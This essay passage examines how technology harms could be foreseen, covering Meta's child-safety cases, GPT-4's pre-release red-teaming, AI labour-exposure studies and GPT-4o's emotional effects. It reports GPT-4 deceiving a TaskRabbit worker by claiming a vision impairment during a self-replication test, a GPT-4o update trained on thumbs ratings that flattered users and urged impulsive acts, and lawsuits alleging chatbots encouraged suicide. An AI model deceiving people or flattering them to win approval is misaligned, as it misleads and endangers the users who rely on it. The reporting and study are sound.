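Judge Biedscheid limited users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month and ordered Meta to hide like counts from them, as ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports. He did not ban infinite scrolling or autoplay, because all the large platforms use them and a ban on one company would mainly help its rivals. He also thought such a ban might violate the constitutional protection of speech. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, argues that judges should never use nuisance law to redesign services that carry speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

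A third trial, brought by four states and held in Oakland, California, stopped on 26 August before any verdict on what Meta knew. The company agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Ortutay and Chan report that an independent auditor will assess how well the new features work. Meta will release about 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay as much between them.

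In a separate New Mexico case about privacy, a court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about how it handled personal data (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

### What anyone could have foreseen

Zuckerberg had some evidence about social comparison before he launched Facebook. In October 2003 he put up Facemash, a site where Harvard students chose the more attractive of two classmates from their photographs. He took it down within days after complaints. He could have predicted that a site full of students' photographs and friend lists would make some of them feel worse, but not how much worse, or that the site would one day matter in a country where hardly anyone yet had a phone.

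Other risks became foreseeable as the company made new decisions. When it admitted teenagers alongside adults, parents and police already knew from chat rooms that some adults would use the site to find children. When it added features meant to keep people scrolling, it could have asked how they would affect people who already found it hard to stop. A pre-release assessment in 2004 would have missed much of this, because the product that caused the harm did not exist yet. The company needed a new assessment for each large change, and for each country where it could not read what people were posting.

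Meta is still making such decisions. Biedscheid remarked that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet seemed surprised that they misused its AI chatbots. He called such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

Only a limited rollout could have shown the size of Facebook's effect on mental health, and Facebook had one. The site spread college by college for over two years, partly because it needed time to add servers, while a survey was already recording how students felt. Researchers could have compared colleges with and without Facebook by about 2007, when the site had tens of millions of users. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin published their comparison when it had nearly three billion. A staggered launch in Myanmar would have been less informative, because an army's hate campaign depends on national reach and might not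 appear in a trial confined to one city.

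## GPT-4, 2022–2023: a pre-release assessment and a forecast of effects on work

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it recruited outsiders to look for ways the model could cause harm. It published many of their findings, along with its own, in the *GPT-4 System Card*. The card covers twelve kinds of risk. Two of them, GPT-4's effect on jobs and the possibility that its release would speed up a race between developers, are effects on society that no test of a model can measure.

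More than 50 experts tested GPT-4 before its release, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, disinformation, law, education, health care and economics. They started with an early version that had minimal safeguards. OpenAI's staff used the results to retrain the model, then tested it again. Much of the retraining used GPT-4 as a grader. People wrote a multiple-choice rubric with categories such as plain refusal, evasive refusal and harmful answer. The grader used it to classify each answer, and training rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and for not refusing innocent ones.

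OpenAI admitted that its testers were a narrow group. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they probably gave more attention to risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The company also designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English. Facebook's moderation had failed in Myanmar partly because few of its reviewers could read the posts there.

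The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The centre found the model ineffective at the full task, but it did not have the final version and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI released the model while acknowledging that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and further training.

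| Risk | Assessment before release | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Expert red-teaming and automated tests | Trained the model to refuse; it answered forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
| False statements | Ratings by people and by GPT-4 | Further training; scores at avoiding them rose by 19 to 29 percentage points over GPT-3.5 |
| Copying itself and gaining resources | Trials of earlier versions | Recommended more tests |
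| Users trusting it too much | Some early studies | Changed how it refuses; advised companies building on it to warn their users |
| Effects on work | Existing research and talks with business partners | Promised surveys and experiments |
| Speeding up a race | Expert forecasters and a study of international effects | Spent six months on safety work before launch |

The other six headings were unfair treatment of groups, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and interactions with other systems. None of the twelve covered users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, appears in a footnote.

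### What OpenAI only noted

OpenAI could address the first four risks in the table, at least partly, by changing the model. For effects on work, it could only describe what might happen. It wrote that GPT-4 or its successors might automate some jobs and lower some wages, that even work requiring years of training, such as legal services, would eventually be affected, and that earlier waves of automation had increased inequality. It reported no new measurements of these effects, and these concerns did not lead it to change the release.

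OpenAI studied the race more carefully, recruiting forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing, publicity and pricing model of the launch would affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration of the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI did not wait, and it published the direction of these forecasts but not their size. Readers therefore cannot judge how much a delay would have helped, or whether it would have justified keeping a useful product from people for half a year.

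OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. It said it would share more details with selected third parties and was committed to independent auditing.

### Microsoft's form

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had a more orderly procedure for its own products. In June 2022 it published the template for the impact assessment that its product teams complete before they begin development (Microsoft, 2022). For each intended use of its system, a team lists the groups of people affected, the possible benefits and harms to each group, who will oversee the system, and what happens when it fails. The team must also consider misuse, including whether the consequences would differ for marginalised groups.

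The form includes three questions to identify "sensitive uses": whether the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. Reviewers sign the form, and the team updates it at least once a year, when adding a use, and before each new release stage.

The form would have prompted some questions that the GPT-4 testers had little chance of raising, such as which countries and languages the system would reach next. But it depends on a list of intended uses. A team can write that list for a spelling checker, but a list for GPT-4 would have left out most of what its customers went on to do. Teams also use the form to assess harm one person at a time. They could honestly answer its question about whether a system could affect an individual's access to employment without considering how many jobs there will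 be.

### A trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before their first release. Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models that went through this review. Some members of the public had probably already used it by then. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, relaying an investigation by *The New Yorker*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard of the trial informally after an OpenAI board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

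Microsoft changed its account of the Bing chatbot tests in India. In February 2023 it gave a limited group of users a new Bing with a chatbot, which told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that its name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Sydney months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing chat in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It may have used earlier models in 2020, but that statement does not cover what it tested in 2022. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later denied to *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had.

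A small trial abroad might have been a sensible staged release, since such trials are meant to find problems. Semafor found that early testers did report problems with the chatbot, but Sydney still behaved strangely in front of a much larger audience in February. Microsoft revealed in March that the new Bing also ran on GPT-4, so people outside both companies were using the model at least a month before OpenAI published its assessment.

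### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is to release a series of gradually stronger systems and learn from each. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, gives the reasons. OpenAI argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that is generally smarter than people, is coming, society will cope better with a gradual transition than with a sudden one. People need time to use weaker systems, find out what they dislike about them, adapt the economy and write laws while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI says developers need the experience too, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.

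OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which was why it at first held back GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous instead, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one.

Collingridge also favoured trial and error, but he wanted the trials to be small. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and announced a rival chatbot in February. The next day Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, launched the new Bing, saying "the race starts today". Critics therefore object that OpenAI had already set off the race its system card warned about by the time it published the card.

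The disagreement depends on when people can first use an early version of powerful AI and when the powerful system itself arrives. Iterative deployment works only if each release does more to prepare society than to speed up the next system. Suppose people begin to prepare only once they can use an early version. Releasing that version two years sooner gives them two more years, as long as the powerful system still arrives when it would have anyway. If the release also attracts so much money and talent that the powerful system arrives three years sooner, they have one year less to prepare than if the early version had not been released sooner.

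Without ChatGPT, some company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, because the technology was not new. Businesses could already pay for access to similar OpenAI models, and Google had chatbots in the laboratory. But Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until others had released comparable systems. So at least one company was able to hold back for about a year. ChatGPT very likely brought the race forward, but nobody knows by how much, since we can't observe what would have happened without it.

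OpenAI had written that it would "significantly change our plans" if the drawbacks of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how it would determine when that had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to an imaginary one in which ExxonMobil praises environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

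### Rating 19,265 tasks

Three days after GPT-4's release, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published the estimate of effects on work that the system card had lacked. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task or its component activities, raters decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They chose among three ratings:

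- **E0**: the model saves little or no time, or makes the work worse.
- **E1**: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, would halve the time.
- **E2**: the model alone would not, but software built on top of it could.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2. The half reflects the extra investment needed to build and adopt the software. Take an invented job, an events assistant with ten equally important tasks:

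| Task | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write invitations | E1 | 1 |
| Summarise feedback forms | E1 | 1 |
| Translate the programme | E1 | 1 |
| Answer questions about bookings | E2 | 0.5 |
| Update the guest database | E2 | 0.5 |
| Collect and compare suppliers' prices | E2 | 0.5 |
| Design posters | E2 | 0.5 |
| Set out chairs | E0 | 0 |
| Greet guests | E0 | 0 |
| Repair a microphone | E0 | 0 |

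The total is 5 out of 10, so the job is 50 per cent exposed. A job made up of ten E2 tasks would get the same score, even though a chatbot alone would not halve the time for any of them and good software would halve it for all of them.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with at least 50 per cent exposed. Newspapers repeated both figures widely. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to E2. With software left out, 3 per cent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed, and with software counted in full, up to 49 per cent did. The events assistant's exposure would be 30 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second.

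Better-paid jobs, including those of writers, interpreters and survey researchers, tended to be more exposed. No workers in the jobs that need the least preparation, such as dishwashing, passed the 50 per cent mark, compared with about a third of workers in jobs that need two to four years of preparation.

The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology much better than they knew the jobs. GPT-4 also rated every task, and its ratings matched the humans' about two-thirds of the time. Some results were odd. For example, barbers were rated as fairly exposed because the method counts a barber's minor tasks without regard to how important they are. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged these problems and warned that most of their analysis would be invalid if occupations cannot be split into tasks.

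### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Suppose each of the events assistant's tasks takes four hours of a 40-hour week, and the model and its software halve the time for the seven exposed tasks. Those tasks would take 14 hours instead of 28, and the whole job 26 instead of 40.

The same exposure score of 50 per cent is consistent with several outcomes for the assistants. An employer who wants the same number of events needs 35 per cent fewer hours of work and could keep 13 of 20 assistants. But events are now cheaper to organise, and if customers respond by ordering 54 per cent more of them, the employer needs all 20 assistants again. The assistants might also spend the spare hours on something the firm never had time for.

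Eloundou and colleagues deliberately designed their measure not to distinguish between models helping workers and replacing them, and they did not predict how fast firms would adopt the models. Laws, habits and distrust can keep a firm from using software that would save it time. The measure is best used to decide where to look for effects, and economists soon used it that way.

### What the payrolls showed

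Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for those effects in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) they sorted occupations partly by Eloundou and colleagues' scores. After adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 20 per cent from its 2022 peak, according to Stanford figures that Saunders cites in *AI Politics 13*.

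Other economists found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 2 per cent. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing in a way that suggested disruption by AI.

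The Stanford and Yale results are compatible. If young people in exposed occupations are, say, 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment changes the total by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which would hardly show in national statistics. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm accounts for some of this, but not for cuts a firm makes specifically to junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

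Usage data can help distinguish what a model could do from what people use it for. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure they called observed exposure. It starts from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings but counts a task only to the extent that people use Claude for it at work, giving more weight to tasks Claude does by itself. In computing and mathematical occupations, a model could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 per cent. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 per cent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant.

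The 2023 ratings picked out roughly the right occupations, and the early signs of harm are among people trying to enter them. The ratings could not have shown this, because they don't distinguish between new and experienced workers in the same job. They are also becoming outdated. The raters imagined a person working faster with a chatbot's help, but models now complete long tasks on their own, and Anthropic (2026) reports early evidence that jobs like software engineering are "changing radically". Most of the payroll evidence comes from before that change.

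### Research that the company owns

Much of the best evidence of harm belongs to the companies whose products might be causing it. OpenAI's economic researchers were originally part of a team that advised on readiness for AGI. When the company disbanded that team in October 2024, the economists moved under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran political adviser, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

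Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team and a co-author of OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) cites sources who told *WIRED* that his farewell message described the team as torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left. Some of *WIRED*'s sources thought the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about lost jobs and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. The Danish workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, or a quarter of an hour a day. The two groups had different jobs and tools, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would expect much larger effects.

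OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covers disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but because it also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that the company should fix the problems it finds, or that it should not publish a problem until it has a fix.

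In spring 2026, anonymous sources told *The New York Times* that OpenAI followed the second policy. Saunders, summarising the article, lists five projects that Lehane reportedly stopped or sidelined. They covered AI's environmental impact, differences in use between men and women, differences in use between town and country, ChatGPT's influence on users' career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That is a fair reason to avoid forecasting the economy decades ahead, but a weak reason not to count who uses a product. As with the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol, readers cannot tell whether an unwelcome result would have been published.

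In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for outside economists to study AI's effects, in some cases using the company's data. This should help, though OpenAI still chooses the projects. It tells applicants that it may follow up proposals matching its current research priorities and must approve any use of its data.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched its own research body, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026. It combines three existing teams, which test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use them, and track their effects on the economy. Its recruits include Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI and will connect the institute's economic work to model training. Anthropic promised that the institute would use information available only to builders of frontier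 models and report "candidly" what it learned.

Its agenda, published in May, includes plans to release more detailed usage data more often and to act as an "early warning signal" of disruption at work. One question on the agenda is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior tasks they used to learn from. Another is whether AI companies and governments could together slow the spread of AI in particular industries, much as a central bank slows an economy by raising interest rates. The answer could affect how a company releases a model, whereas nothing in the GPT-4 card's section on work affected that model's release.

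The institute is part of Anthropic, and its head, Jack Clark, co-founded the company. Anthropic says the institute will shape its decisions and inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust also helped write the agenda. This gives the researchers a way to reach people with power, which the Chicago scientists of 1945 never had. But neither the launch statement nor the agenda guarantees them the right to publish what the company would rather not make public.

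Anthropic has published some unwelcome results. Saunders mentions an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool did not finish much faster and understood their work less well. He also notes that an internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak. Bad news about AI does not always hurt Anthropic, however. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulations that suit it. An economist who doubts either company's conclusions can check them against payroll records, but has to ask the companies for data on what people use the models for.

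## GPT-4o, 2024–2026: emotional effects that release tests missed

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, on 13 May 2024 to both free and paying ChatGPT users. It could handle speech and images as well as text, and many users found it unusually warm. Its disputed effects on society concern mental health, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, delusions and suicide.

The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covered catastrophic risks. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the work said staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers finished in a single week. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week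 was enough. He added that if the results had been alarming, the company would have launched an earlier version it had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

People suing OpenAI later repeated the charge, including the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. The hurry is well documented, but running the same tests more slowly would probably not have helped him. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own, so a model could pass all of them and still encourage a lonely teenager to confide in nobody else.

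OpenAI recognized that people might grow attached to the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published three months after the launch, describes early testers who spoke to the model as if they shared a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases benign. It thought that talking to a chatbot might benefit lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact, and it promised further study. It did not score emotional reliance or set a limit for it.

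OpenAI had measured persuasion much more thoroughly than emotional reliance. It surveyed more than 3,800 people to test whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions, and questioned participants again a week later. The framework listed persuasion as a risk category but not emotional reliance.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every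 conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

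Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer might score 0.8 on the older signals and 0.6 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer might score 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.58. If they make up three-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68. People usually rate an answer long before they learn whether the business will fail, so the ratings measure how the answer feels rather than how well the advice turns out.

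OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of feedback from the buttons, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial separately. The model's memory of past conversations also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases.

The update had passed through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result |
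|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help given to malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Included no measure of sycophancy |
| Trials by expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

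The A/B test, which compared users of the old and new versions, was a poor way to detect flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones. Flattery that earned good ratings in training should also earn them in the test.

OpenAI had to weigh good figures against some testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call" without saying who made it. The company already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but nearly a year after GPT-4o's release, their work was still not part of the process for approving a model.

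OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on people's judgement or imperfect measurements, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on trials, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

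OpenAI reversed its mistake easily, which Collingridge would have approved of. But users spotted this fault within days because the change was abrupt and exaggerated. If a model had made some people slightly more dependent on it each month, the effect would have been much harder to notice. The withdrawal also did nothing about harm that earlier versions might have caused, including any part they played in the death of Adam Raine two weeks before the update.

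### Four weeks with a chatbot

By then OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run the first large experiment on ChatGPT's emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition combined a way of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on subjects the participant chose). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control.

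The first results were published in March 2025 in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary MIT Media Lab wrote jointly with OpenAI. It linked voice to better well-being when people used it briefly and to worse well-being when they used it for long periods each day. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less dependence. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

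The revision is easier to defend. The finding in favour of voice came from comparing people who had spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, but the kind of chatbot they were given could have affected how long they used it. If it did, adjusting for time can undo the benefit of assigning people at random.

Even so, a null result from 981 people does not rule out real effects. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a trial with about 330 users in each mode can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one if the researchers adjust for how each person felt at the start. The experiments that paid people to leave Facebook found effects of 0.09 standard deviations or less. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial also could not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

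As in surveys of social media, the link between heavy use and poor outcomes could run in either direction, or something else, such as losing a job, could cause both. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how much to use it, so they could not tell these possibilities apart. They could have done so by limiting chatbot time for a randomly chosen group of participants.

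OpenAI's own data show how misleading comparisons between voice and text can be when users choose which to use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion, such as pet names or requests for support, in real conversations. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users showed more signs of emotion per message. The two measures differ somewhat, but a likely reason for the reversal is that, outside the trial, people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice.

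Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million conversations. Most had little emotional content, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. As with Facebook, an average could hide serious harm to a few users. Both studies left out people who said they were under 18, so neither could have measured the effect on teenagers like Raine.

In a later study of new college students, described by 404 Media, texting with a random stranger significantly reduced loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not. This suggests that a chatbot is a weak remedy for loneliness. The same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier, but this again does not show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first.

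### Counting people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users might be in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three figures for users active in a given week:

- 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.
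- 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Platformer noted that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. Because the categories overlap, adding them together would count some people twice.

The estimates are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. If 1,000 out of a million users were in danger, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Its definitions were also open to interpretation, and clinicians who rated the model's answers to such users agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

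Even an accurate count could not show that ChatGPT had caused the distress. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, whatever software they use. The chatbot might have persuaded some of the 1.2 million who mentioned suicide to call a friend and pushed others closer to acting, and the weekly total could be the same either way. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow similar people who had used different versions of the model, or none. OpenAI is well placed to compare versions because it already gives different ones to different users.

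### A score for emotional reliance

In the same announcement, OpenAI said its standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. GPT-4o had launched 17 months earlier.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first scores that day. The test used conversations chosen because OpenAI's existing models had handled them badly, and another AI model checked whether each answer broke the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. The August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released before the test existed, passed 50.7 per cent of the time, and an updated version from October passed 97.6 per cent. Clinicians compared the updated version with GPT-4o and found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers in conversations that suggested emotional reliance.

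OpenAI later made the test more realistic. In August 2025 it had listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short, and a test that grades one final answer can miss a model that goes wrong halfway through. For newer models, a simulated user keeps talking and responds to whatever the model says, and graders check every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update of 6 August, reports these scores along with a separate set for users under 18. All are percentages, and higher is better:

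| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | Emotional reliance, under-18 test | Self-harm, simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7 | Not reported | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5 | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8 | 94.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5 | 92.7 | 91.1 |

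OpenAI now measures emotional reliance before release, though the scores have not steadily improved. OpenAI regards GPT-5.6 Sol's result as comparable to the June model's, but the score counts single replies, so small differences can add up. If failures were independent, at least one would occur in 20 replies about 20 per cent of the time at the June model's rate, and about 55 per cent of the time at Sol's. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because failures probably cluster in a few conversations and OpenAI deliberately makes the simulated users difficult.

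The self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount, as the share of replies that broke the rules tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate why the online and offline results differed. This looks similar to its choice in April 2025, when it trusted a trial on users over a warning from another source. The evidence was better this time, since the company had looked for harmful replies instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a short online experiment may include few suicidal users, which is a good reason to run a difficult offline test as well.

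Another limitation of all these scores is that they show only whether a model violated OpenAI's policy. A model could follow every rule about attachment while its users saw their friends less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *GPT 5.5* about that model's mental health results, in which he saw no improvement.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help at home. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, several over suicides.

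Families and users kept filing cases in 2026, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes "mounting litigation". One mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

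Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over a different kind of harm. They say ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero, and this contributed to her death. No court has yet tested the claim that it did (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)).

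These plaintiffs have chat logs, a kind of evidence that was mostly missing from the cases against Meta. The logs can contain the chatbot's exact words to a person in the hours before a death, which makes it easier to judge whether the chatbot behaved badly. It is still hard to know what the person would have done without it, particularly if they were already ill, and weekly percentages can't settle that for an individual.

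### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

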